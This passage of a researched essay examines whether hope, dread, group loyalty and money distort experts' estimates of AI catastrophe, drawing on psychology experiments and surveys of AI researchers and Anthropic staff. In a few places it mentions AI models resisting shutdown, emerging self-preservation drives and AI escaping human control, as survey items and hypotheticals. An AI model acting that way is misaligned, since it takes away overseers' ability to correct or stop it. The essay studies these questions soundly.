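Two further experiments, about a bomb that would fall either on a city or on empty fields, found no such difference. Harris suspected this was because the farmer could still keep his daughter out of the orchard, whereas nobody could do anything about the bomb. In the next experiment, all participants read that the apples were poisonous. Some also read that the farmer wanted their estimate to help him decide whether to put up an electric fence. They gave estimates about three points higher than participants who read that the farmer had no options left.

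The last experiment concerned debris falling from air force training flights. Greater severity raised estimates when the air force was still choosing a site, but not when it had no alternative. But the difference between these two results was not statistically significant, so the evidence that control matters is weaker than it first appears.

Harris concludes that people were allowing for the consequences of a mistake, not expressing fear. The poisoned apples were just as frightening when the farmer could do nothing. Since fear usually accompanies a lack of control, fear should have raised estimates most in that case.

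If Harris is right, severity should raise p(doom) most among people who expect their estimates to influence what happens, such as safety researchers and government advisers. But the effect in the orchard experiment was small. Raising an estimate from 50% to 55% corresponds to a *k* of about 1.2, which would raise a credence of 10% to 12%. Human extinction is far worse than one death in a story and might produce a much larger *k*, but these experiments can't show whether it does.

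*Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* offers an explanation that doesn't involve motive. People have limited time to imagine outcomes, so it makes sense for them to imagine the most important ones more often than their probabilities alone would justify. They then overestimate those outcomes because examples come easily to mind. This explanation suggests that experts should overestimate the best outcomes of AI as well as the worst, but the evidence is mixed. In *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) cite a study in which people overestimated both good and bad outcomes compared with neutral ones, but also a failure to replicate the result for good outcomes. The explanation also doesn't easily account for the difference that the farmer's options made.

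Professional forecasters also let severity affect their statements about likelihood. In *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues (2024) tested 363 weather professionals in Southeast Asia. The forecasters read the numerical probability that bad weather would cause some harm, then chose a warning from a grid with likelihood in the rows and severity in the columns. They could express severity through the column, but they still tended to choose a higher likelihood for severe harms than for minor ones with the same stated probability. The effect was just as strong among forecasters with more experience of such warnings.

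In a pilot study, the effect appeared in the Philippines but not Indonesia. In the main study, it appeared in Indonesia and Vietnam but not the Philippines or Malaysia. When Liefgreen and colleagues used the forecasters' own severity ratings instead of the intended ones, they found the effect in every country.

These forecasters already had the probability, so the study shows that severity can change what experts communicate, though it may not change what they believe. Harris thinks it probably changes beliefs too. One reason is a bargaining experiment in which people buying or selling a truck privately guessed the other side's limit. Their guesses were too hopeful, and when they learned the real limit, some stuck to their guess and concluded that the other side was lying. But this evidence is indirect, and Harris accepts that the question is hard to settle.

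### Expecting the worst as protection

Pessimism can also protect the pessimist. In 1986 the psychologists Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor described "defensive pessimism", in which anxious people set low expectations before a test or performance. Failure then hurts less, and worrying about it makes them prepare. In 2006 Kate Sweeny and colleagues discussed a related habit called bracing, in which people become less optimistic as they get closer to learning an outcome.

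Harris describes a 1998 experiment by Taylor and Shepperd in which people believed that researchers were testing them for a medical condition. Participants' usual optimism disappeared when they thought the condition was serious and expected the results soon, but severity made no difference when they expected no results. Harris attributes this pattern to a wish not to "jinx" the outcome, but it also fits the idea that people were bracing for bad news.

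Bracing is an unlikely explanation for most high estimates of AI risk. Someone who expects a catastrophe in thirty years would have to live with dread until then to lessen the shock, and nobody would survive extinction to benefit from having braced for it. Bracing is more plausible among people who expect the decisive moment within a year or two, or who fear a lesser disaster that they would live through. Defensive pessimism fits safety researchers better, because the outcome depends partly on their own work. A researcher who assumes that a safety method will fail may test it harder. But this pessimism is about the researcher's own project, and it raises their p(doom) only if they come to expect everyone else's methods to fail too.

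Belief in a coming catastrophe may even be comforting. Matthew Billet, a psychologist who studies beliefs about the end of the world, told DW that people can tolerate threats that distress others if they believe that their own actions matter and that a utopia will follow. Some AI safety researchers similarly believe that AI is a great danger, that their work could help avert it, and that humanity will benefit enormously if they succeed. The similarity doesn't show that this belief comforts them, let alone that it is false.

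### Whether pessimists see more clearly

A pessimist might reply that they are simply less deluded than other people. A version of this idea, called depressive realism, became popular in psychology after a 1979 study. It holds that depressed people judge their own performance and their control over events more accurately than others do.

The evidence that depressed people judge more accurately than others is weak. *Depressive realism* (Moore and Fresco, 2012) combined 75 studies of 7,305 people and found an overall effect of only 0.07 standard deviations. Depressed people were also too positive on average, by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.29 for everyone else. The effect nearly disappeared, at 0.03, in studies that had an objective standard of accuracy, compared with 0.15 in studies that had none.

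Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, repeated the 1979 study with newer measures and found no sign of greater realism. According to Disabled World, their samples were 248 people recruited online and 134 students. In the online sample, people with more depressive symptoms overestimated their control. Among the students, symptoms predicted no particular bias. Whether this was a direct replication is debatable, according to InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic*. The researchers changed the design, for example by varying how much control participants really had.

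These studies show that gloom is no evidence of accuracy. Cheerfulness isn't either, since people who were not depressed were too positive as well. The studies don't show that AI pessimists are wrong, because pessimism about AI is not depression, and a cheerful person can put the chance of extinction at 50%.

### Apocalyptic beliefs and perceived risk

If dread raises estimates of AI risk, people who expect the world to end soon might give higher ones. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* describes surveys by Billet and colleagues, published in 2026, of more than 3,400 people in the United States and Canada. In a national sample of 1,409 Americans, nearly a third believed the world would end in their lifetime. People who thought the end was near and that humans would cause it saw greater risk from global threats and supported more extreme action against them. These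 threats included technological ones, and Petrova's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (2026) gives unregulated AI as an example. People who thought divine forces controlled the end were less likely to support prevention.

This doesn't show that apocalyptic beliefs raise estimates of AI risk. Anyone who expects humans to end the world soon must think that at least one human-made threat is serious, and worry about AI may have led some people to expect the end of the world. The participants were members of the public, not AI experts, and they judged technological risk in general instead of giving a p(doom). To find out whether dread raises experts' estimates, researchers would need to measure the same experts' anxiety and p(doom) several times and see which tends to change first.

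## How group identity, career and money bear on an estimate

People can have a stake in an estimate of AI risk even if they feel neither hope nor dread about AI itself. A safety researcher may lose friends and a career by deciding that the danger is slight, and a start-up founder may lose investors by deciding that it is grave.

### Why people might side with their group

The legal scholar Dan Kahan studies "identity-protective cognition", the tendency to weigh evidence in ways that keep one in agreement with one's group. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) explains why people do this. An ordinary person who is wrong about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, because one person's votes and purchases are too small to matter. But someone who disagrees with their community about it may lose other members' trust, their standing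 and even work. Each person therefore has good reason to believe what their group believes, although everyone suffers when whole groups do this.

Kahan and colleagues think such pressure is rare and arises only when a factual claim has become a badge of group membership. Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example.

To test the theory, they showed 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented study. Some people read that the study tested a skin cream, and others that it compared cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. In one version, crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without a ban and fell in 21. The cities with a ban did better, since crime rose in 75% of them and in 84% of the others, but the ban can look harmful at a glance because 223 is the largest number.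 For other participants, the researchers swapped the column headings, so the same figures counted against the ban.

Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. People who had scored well on a test of numeracy (skill with numbers) did better on the skin cream version, whatever their politics. On the gun version, numeracy helped mainly if the right answer suited the person's politics. Less numerate people were 25 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data supported their side than when the data contradicted it. Among highly numerate people, the gap was 45 points.

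Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people accept a first impression they like and check the arithmetic only when they dislike it. If the same were true of AI experts, who are unusually good at finding flaws in arguments, the most skilled of them might be the most partisan.

### Whether skilled reasoners are more partisan

Most later studies have not confirmed that numerate people polarise more. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) count one independent replication (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results. One of the mixed results came from a preregistered 2021 study of about 3,000 people, in which Persson and colleagues found no general tendency for numerate people to polarise more.

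Kahan has disputed some of these failures. In correspondence published as *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), he complained that two researchers had announced a failed replication in print but privately conceded to him that their study couldn't support that conclusion. Their paper, *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found motivated reasoning in general, but not the extra effect of numeracy. Kahan and his co-authors have also argued that small samples of easily recruited volunteers may miss the effect.

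Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to meet that objection. They tested 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel on five political topics, after one of the original researchers confirmed that the panel was suitable. More numerate people outperformed less numerate people by the same amount whether or not the right answer suited their politics. On gun control, the pattern was if anything the reverse of what Kahan found. When the right answer suited people's politics, accuracy rose by 19 points among the less numerate and 2 points among the more numerate, though this difference could be due to chance.

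Group loyalty may still matter, because across all five topics people were 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their side. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* similarly found that numerate people made smaller errors overall but leaned towards their own side about as much as others did. So expertise in AI probably doesn't make people more partisan, but it may not make them less partisan either.

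### When different priors look like loyalty

People can favour their own side's evidence without any motive. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) criticises the two standard experiments in this field. One presents the same study with opposite results, and the other attributes the same message to opposite parties. Both change how much participants like what they read, but also other things that affect reasoning, such as how well the material fits their prior beliefs.

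Suppose two people think that studies of gun bans get the right answer 80% of the time. One is 90% sure beforehand that bans reduce crime, and the other is 90% sure that bans don't. Both then read a study that finds a ban reduced crime. By Bayes' rule, the believer should be 97% sure the study is right and the doubter only 31% sure, so the doubter has good reason to look harder for a mistake. To an observer, both would seem to be judging the study by their politics, even if neither cared which answer was true.

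The same applies to an experiment in which an AI model resists being switched off. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% may reasonably suspect the experiment's design, while someone who puts it at 60% may reasonably accept it. But loyalty may have shaped their priors.

Attempts to separate the effects of prior opinions from those of group loyalty have given conflicting results. When Stagnaro and colleagues adjusted for opinions that participants had given beforehand, the advantage of a congenial answer fell only from 9.3 to 8.1 points. This suggests that prior opinions explain little of the advantage, though a short question can't capture everything a person believes about a topic. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, tested 1,000 people and found that numeracy increased polarisation between people with different prior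 opinions, but not between people with different political identities.

Clearer information seems to help more than harder thinking. When Yu and Opfer drew the figures as shaded lines instead of printing them in a table, accuracy was 75% higher, regardless of people's politics. In two large experiments, *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* found that people relied less on their party's position when they knew more about a policy, but not when they just thought harder. This resembles the dot experiment, in which only people who counted the dots largely escaped wishful thinking, but nobody can make the evidence about extinction as clear as the dots were.

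Optimists and pessimists often accuse each other of ignoring evidence altogether, but *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt such accusations. The team included researchers who disagreed about whether conservatives, extremists or neither are especially rigid. They considered 44 measures of rigidity and could agree on only one, how little people change their minds when they see evidence. In two studies, 6,181 Americans rated the accuracy of political statements, read evidence supporting them, and rated them again. Depending on the topic, 54% to 68% moved towards the evidence and 11% to 25% moved away from it.

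More conservative and more extreme participants moved slightly less than others, by at most 1.5 points per standard deviation on a scale from −100 to 100. Someone with a p(doom) of 95% may therefore be almost as open to evidence as someone at 20%. This comparison is rough, because the participants had no careers at stake. The main results also compare political groups with each other, so they don't show whether each group resisted the evidence it disliked.

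### Doomers and accelerationists

"Doomer" is a common and usually unfriendly name for a pessimist about AI. Accelerationists want AI to develop faster, and tend to think that the danger is small or that delay would do more harm. Many experts belong to neither camp, but for those who do belong to one, a p(doom) can show which group they belong to, as Kahan describes.

Many safety researchers came to the field through online rationality forums or effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good. These communities have spent many years discussing how AI might cause a catastrophe. Accelerationists more often come from start-ups and investment, where people talk about what technology has achieved and about past panics that came to nothing. Newcomers to either group may therefore hear many more arguments for its side than for the other, and honestly conclude that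 its side is stronger.

Members of a camp also tend to rely on each other's judgement. If ten researchers say 50% because they all trust the same colleague, their estimates amount to a single opinion. This is an error, but not necessarily a motivated one.

Safety researchers can reply that most of the social pressure outside their community pushes people to dismiss the risk, because the idea of machines killing everyone sounds like science fiction. They may have needed a sympathetic community to consider it seriously. They can also reply that they have had many years to find flaws in their own arguments. Both replies are reasonable, but a community that helps people take an idea seriously can also make it awkward for them to change their minds.

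The range of views that each camp tolerates gives some idea of how heavily it penalizes dissent. Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate is above 95% and Paul Christiano's was 46%, yet both are prominent in AI safety. A safety researcher probably loses little by saying 20% instead of 60%. Saying 0.1% is riskier, since it suggests that colleagues are wasting their time. Accelerationists can likewise admit to some risk more easily than they can support a halt to development. Loyalty may therefore help explain why people stay on one side of the argument, but it doesn't explain their exact estimates well.

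Kahan's theory also fits some experts badly. A voter's mistake about climate change is harmless, but a mistake by the head of safety at an AI company could help cause a disaster, which gives that person a strong reason to be accurate. Most experts have much less influence, so their position is closer to the voter's.

### Choosing a field or changing one's mind

Even if safety researchers are more pessimistic than other AI researchers, working in the field may not have changed their beliefs, because people who already think the danger is serious are more likely to join it.

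Suppose that 800 of 1,000 young researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the other 200 put it at 30%, for an average of 10%. If 2% of the less worried group and 20% of the more worried group go into AI safety, it will gain 16 people from the first group and 40 from the second. Their average estimate will be about 23%, although nobody has changed their estimate.

If the most worried employees resign from an AI company, the average estimate of catastrophic risk among those who remain will fall. But some people join AI companies because they are worried and want to make the technology safer, so a company's staff may be more pessimistic than its commercial interests would suggest.

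Selection and distortion can produce identical survey results but have different implications. If safety researchers were worried before they joined the field, their salaries can't explain the worry. But their agreement is then weaker evidence of danger than it looks, because most people who found the arguments unconvincing went elsewhere. The same is true when an AI company's staff agree that its products are safe.

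### Coming to believe one's own side

Debating tournaments remove the problem of selection, because debaters don't choose which side to argue. In *Self-Persuasion* (2021), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. Organisers announced a motion, assigned teams to a side at random and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debate, the researchers asked debaters how likely it was that statements relevant to the motion were true. For a motion regretting free movement in the EU, for example, one statement was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. Accurate answers gave debaters a better chance of a cash prize.

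Debaters who would later support or oppose a motion held the same beliefs on average before they knew the motion or their side. After preparing, those assigned to support the motion gave facts that favoured it a probability 7.2 percentage points higher than their opponents did, and were 5.9 points more confident that the supporting side would win most of the debates in other rooms. Because that second question excluded their own debate, it measured their confidence in the case rather than in their own skill.

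Hearing the other side for an hour did not remove these gaps. The gap in factual beliefs narrowed to about 5 points, while the gap in confidence widened to about 8. Debaters also divided money between charities, one of which was relevant to the motion, but their choices showed no clear effect before the debate.

A prize of €50 instead of €5 also did not significantly reduce either gap. More experienced and successful debaters distorted the facts less, but were just as overconfident in their side's case. Judges at the tournaments predicted that debaters would persuade themselves, so knowing about the bias doesn't eliminate it.

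This was partly because debaters spent more effort on arguments for their own side and didn't allow for this afterwards, a mistake anyone could make without wanting to believe either side. But debaters also had something to gain from believing their case, since those who happened to agree with their assigned side scored higher. Imperfect Cognitions' *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) describes an earlier experiment in which people became more confident that they had done well on an intellectual test when they learned that they could earn money by persuading others of this. Greater confidence also made them more persuasive.

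These effects are real but modest. The debaters' shift was about a fifth of the average shift in laboratory studies. If both sides contributed equally to the 7.2-point gap, each moved by 3.6 points, for example from 50% to 53.6%. The same change in the odds would raise a p(doom) of 10% to only 11.4%, or lower it to 8.8%. But the debaters had prepared for 15 minutes, whereas a company's lobbyist or a campaigner against AI may argue one side for ten years. Nobody knows whether the effect would keep growing.

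### What each side stands to gain

Money can influence beliefs too. Schwardmann and colleagues cite an experiment with 99 people in which a commission for recommending an investment made advisers 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves. They also cite a study of squatters, some of whom received legal title to their land more or less by chance. Those who did came to view free markets more favourably. Receiving shares in an AI company could similarly change an engineer's beliefs.

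If Anthropic reached the $2 trillion valuation that some expect from its stock market listing, an employee who owned 0.001 per cent of the company would have shares worth $20 million. Other interests are harder to value in money, and most groups have some that favour a high estimate of the risk and some that favour a low one.

| Group | What they might gain from a low estimate | What they might gain from a high estimate |
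|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff | share value, salary, status, freedom to keep building | a sense that their product is important, standing among safety-minded colleagues |
| Safety researchers | credit for methods that work | funding, standing, a sense that their life's work matters |
| Prominent sceptics | attention for opposing the warnings, consistency with past statements | attention for changing sides |
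| Prominent pessimists | attention for changing sides | attention for dramatic warnings, consistency with past statements |

A safety researcher benefits when other people believe a catastrophe is possible, but would not benefit from the catastrophe itself and would prefer a false alarm. A laboratory employee also wants to survive, and must do so to benefit from any shares they own. Personal survival gives everyone the same reason to be accurate, but it may influence them less than next year's grant or share price.

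### Whether talk of doom is marketing

Some critics think the AI industry spreads fear of its own products because fear is profitable. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, describes the industry as accustomed to exaggeration and argues that institutes with corporate leanings help it by speculating about AI's dangers. Grba also notes that research on existential risk attracted money from technology companies, and that its researchers prefer to study speculative dangers rather than well-documented disasters.

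This is partly true. Investors may want to own a technology that sounds powerful enough to end the world, and large companies can afford to comply with strict safety rules that might ruin a small competitor. But an industry can gain from a belief without having created it. Fire insurers gain from the fear of fire, but people fear fire because it burns down houses.

Warning of extinction would also be a risky way to market a product, because it could frighten customers and encourage governments to shut the company down. A company could make its product sound powerful by promising to cure cancer instead. And marketing can't explain the views of pessimists who own no shares and want the companies closed. It more plausibly explains when and how a company publicises its warnings than why its researchers believe them.

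The debating experiments suggest that a claim can be both marketing and sincere. An executive who first exaggerated the danger to impress investors might come to believe the exaggeration after repeating it often enough, and a lobbyist who first played down the danger to prevent regulation might come to believe that it is small.

### Speaking against one's interest

A statement is harder to explain by self-interest when the speaker gives something up to make it, as Jacob Coxon did by resigning from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Coxon criticised both companies and warned that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power. A pretraining researcher's job, unlike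 a safety researcher's, would matter even if AI were not dangerous.

Coxon's resignation is good evidence that Coxon was not just repeating what an employer wanted to hear, but weaker evidence that Coxon had nothing to gain. Employees who leave can often keep the shares they have already earned, and a public resignation can bring attention, new allies and a second career.

It is weaker still as evidence of how dangerous AI is. Coxon's inside knowledge deserves some weight, especially on how the companies behave. But if only 1% of a company's 5,000 employees thought its work intolerably dangerous, 50 people might still resign in protest. Journalists report such resignations but rarely cover employees who saw the same evidence and stayed. A safety researcher who gives up a career after deciding that the danger is slight deserves equal weight.

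A warning from many employees at once would avoid some of these problems. Suppose a large share of the staff at two rival AI companies said their strongest internal models couldn't be released safely. They would have seen models that outsiders haven't, and many would presumably lose money if their company held back its best products. Loyalty to one employer couldn't explain why the two groups agreed.

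When employees oppose releasing a model, their fears could have spread from colleague to colleague, and calling a model too powerful to release flatters the people who built it. A model can also be too dangerous to release without being likely to kill everyone. It might help criminals break into computers, for example, so an employee who opposes a release could have a p(doom) of 1% or 90%.

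## What surveys show about AI experts' wishes and their risk estimates

If motive affects estimates of AI risk, experts who want AI to advance quickly should tend to think it safer than experts who want it stopped. Researchers can test this only by asking the same people what they want and what they believe, and most surveys cover only beliefs. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked about both.

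### What Field's respondents wanted and believed

Field emailed 1,090 people with experience or publications in machine learning, and 111 answered. Most of those emailed had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They also chose when humanity should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. The options were never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible.

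One of the statements was "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". People who wanted AGI soon leaned towards agreement, though their average of 3.4 was closer to neutral. People who wanted humanity never to build it disagreed, with an average of 1.8. The gap is large, at about 1.2 times the standard deviation of all the answers, but the 111 respondents were spread over four options, so either average may come from only a few people. Field didn't ask for a p(doom), so the result concerns beliefs about control, not the probability of a catastrophe.

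Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that people could switch it off and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

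| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
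| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The clusters' views overlap. Since 77% of respondents thought researchers should be concerned and 43% thought the risks were overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

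An honest disagreement about whether AI will have goals could produce most of the "tool" cluster. An AI without goals has no reason to resist being switched off, and an AI that never resists is less likely to cause a catastrophe. People who believed that AGI is too far away to worry about also tended to hold the other reassuring beliefs. This is harder to explain, because a technology can be distant and still uncontrollable. Perhaps some people adopt beliefs because they are reassuring. But anyone who regards today's AI as ordinary software has a reason to think both that AGI is distant and that people can switch AI off.

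Financial interest alone also doesn't explain the averages. People in industry were the most likely to call the risks overstated, as their financial interests would predict, but they were slightly less confident than academics about switching AI off and the least likely to think safety work is a waste of time. These comparisons are fragile. Field's percentages for each occupation are consistent with 57 academics, 14 people in industry and 8 safety researchers, and most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

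### Why wishes and beliefs go together

The explanation from motivated reasoning is that people who look forward to AGI find reasons to think it controllable. It applies equally to people who dislike AI because it threatens artists' incomes or concentrates power, since they have a motive to believe that nobody can control it.

But beliefs can also shape wishes. Let *p* be the probability that AGI escapes control, *B* the benefit if it doesn't and *L* the harm if it does. Building it is worthwhile if (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pL*, that is, if *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*). If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 10%. Suppose 50 experts put *p* at 5% and 50 put it at 30%, for reasons unrelated to their wishes, such as different priors. If they all weigh benefit and harm in this way, the first 50 will want AGI and the other 50 won't, so wishes and beliefs will match perfectly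 even though no wish has influenced any belief.

This explanation is especially likely here because Field asked when we *should* build AGI. Someone who wants AGI's benefits but thinks it can't be controlled would answer "never". The answer is a policy judgement that should depend on the risk, so it is a poor measure of what a person hopes is true.

Experts' training and social circles might shape both their wishes and their risk estimates. Occupation alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 3.4 and 1.8. Academics and people in industry gave similar answers about switching AI off, and the few safety researchers mostly wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon" rather than never. Friends, teachers and reading could still matter within each occupation.

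Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the safety literature. For example, 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, although the paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all. "Scalable oversight", or ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, was unfamiliar to 58%. Among people who knew that term well or fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn off AIs that misbehave, compared with 41% of the rest, but that 15% is only about four people.

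Familiarity explains little of the disagreement. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Half of the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, but only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence, so some had reached the idea without knowing the name.

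The correlation also doesn't show that reading about AI safety changes minds, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. Familiarity with the jargon may also reflect whom someone spends time with. Only 8% were familiar with "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed, and few people encounter that phrase outside the safety community. The most concerned respondents knew a little less about standard machine-learning concepts, so if ignorance discredited a view, it would also count slightly against the pessimists.

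In Field's one experiment, each respondent read one of four texts chosen at random and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts, including an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, warned about advanced technology. The fourth was an ordinary news article about preventing the misuse of AI. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Field suggests that people may be defensive about their views. They may also have heard the arguments before, in which case they had no reason to change their minds. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

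### How much wording and response rates matter

The best-known figures on AI researchers' beliefs come from a much larger survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In 2023, the group surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. A journal published the results only in October 2025, about two years after the survey. No large successor had appeared by early 2026, when Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, still treated it as the most recent large survey of experts.

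AI Impacts asked three different random groups about extinction, wording the question differently for each. The first group estimated the chance that AI advances would lead to extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, and its median answer was 5%. The second group estimated the chance of this happening because people couldn't control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. The third group estimated the chance of the first outcome within 100 years, and its median was 5%.

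These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways it could cause extinction. The inconsistency is in the group's answers rather than any individual's, since each researcher saw only one version of the question. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. The change of wording doubled the median, a far larger effect than preparing an assigned side had on the debaters. Researchers who want to detect motive therefore need to ask everyone exactly the same question.

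Forecasts of when AI will arrive were just as sensitive. The median date by which machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Both questions were about what machines could do better and more cheaply than people, not what companies would adopt. Since every occupation is made up of tasks, the two dates should have been close, but they were 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues add that different ways of asking about the same milestone can move the date by 10 to 15 years. The median for outperforming people at every task changed by about as much between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, moving 13 years closer.

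Only about 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited took part, and roughly 40% of those who did gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Among all the invited researchers, the share could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the others would have given such an answer, to 91%, if all of them would have. If those who didn't take part were half as likely as those who did to give such an answer, the share would be 23%. Worried researchers may be more eager to answer, but so may sceptics who are tired of hearing about doom, so we can't tell whether the 40% figure is too high or too low.

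Many of the survey's respondents were hopeful about AI and still reported a serious risk. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

### Comparing an AI company's staff with the public

Another approach is to compare people who have a large stake in AI with people who don't. For *The AI expectations gap* (2026), Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked Anthropic staff and American adults mostly the same questions. In August 2026, 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults took part, according to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

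The two groups broadly agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about what it would be able to do in the future. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff and 5% of American workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. When the researchers put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median implied US growth rate in 2030 was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public.

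Differences in survey method can't explain such a gap. The public could answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. The staff could only skip a question. The researchers left out the "don't know" answers, but counting them as "no" would lower the public's 39% to between 31% and 34% and widen the gap. Opinions may simply be changing fast, since the public's figure had risen to 44% when pollsters asked a new sample in September.

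Motive or experience could explain the pattern equally well. Anthropic's employees gain if its technology becomes extremely powerful, and wishful thinking should affect forecasts more than judgements about current AI, which anyone can test. But among people who used AI at work, 59% of the staff said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the public. Someone who has watched AI take over much of their own job has good reason to expect more of the same. Enthusiasts are also more likely to join an AI company.

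Sacher and colleagues found that, in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each. This counts against the simplest kind of wishful thinking, since the staff did not avoid the unwelcome conclusion, though owning shares in the company may make it easier to bear.

None of this shows whether Anthropic's staff are optimists or pessimists about catastrophe. Someone who expects Nobel-level AI by 2030 may think that it will cure diseases or that it will escape control. Hubinger, in his warning, and an enthusiastic investor both assume that AI will become very capable.

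### What the arguments reveal

It is hard to infer motives from numerical estimates, so researchers can look at the reasons people give instead. *Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, used several language models to break down arguments about AI from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's interview podcast. It identified 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, compared the reasoning behind each optimistic conclusion with the reasoning behind each pessimistic one, and found the premises on which they disagreed.

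The models sorted the disagreements by type and separated basic ones from those that would disappear if another disagreement were resolved. If people disagreed equally often about every type of premise, each type's share of the basic disagreements would match its share of all the premises.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of basic disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
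| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treated extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure. When arguing about the same topic, optimists and pessimists relied on similar mixes of premises, so neither side argued mainly from values. Pessimists gave slightly longer arguments, averaging 5.85 premises compared with 5.47 for optimists.

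This is good evidence against the idea that optimists and pessimists mainly want different things. The method might have missed values that speakers left unstated, but part of the models' task was to reconstruct missing premises, and a third of the disagreements about AI companionship were about values. But one host chose all the guests, so they are not a representative sample of experts. The thousands of comparisons also reuse the same 193 conclusions, so they are much weaker evidence than thousands of independent comparisons would be.

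The podcast finding is much weaker evidence about motivated belief, because motives can affect beliefs about causes as they affect any other belief. Kahan's participants misread figures about crime, and the debaters changed their estimates of facts. If Kunda is right that people look for a case that would persuade a neutral observer, an expert who wants AI to be safe will argue that progress is gradual, not that safety would be pleasant. Suppose someone is 50% sure that motive drives much of the dispute. They expect a 70% chance of finding mostly disagreement about causes and forecasts if it does, and an 80% chance if it doesn't. The podcast results should lower their confidence only to 47%. The study contains no claim about why the speakers argue as they do.

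### A study that could separate the explanations

To find out whether wishes shape beliefs, researchers would first need to measure wishes separately from risk. They could ask experts when they want AGI, then ask again on the assumption that people could certainly control it. Someone who changes from "never" to "soon" opposed AGI because of the danger. Someone who still answers "never" has other reasons, which could have influenced their view of the danger.

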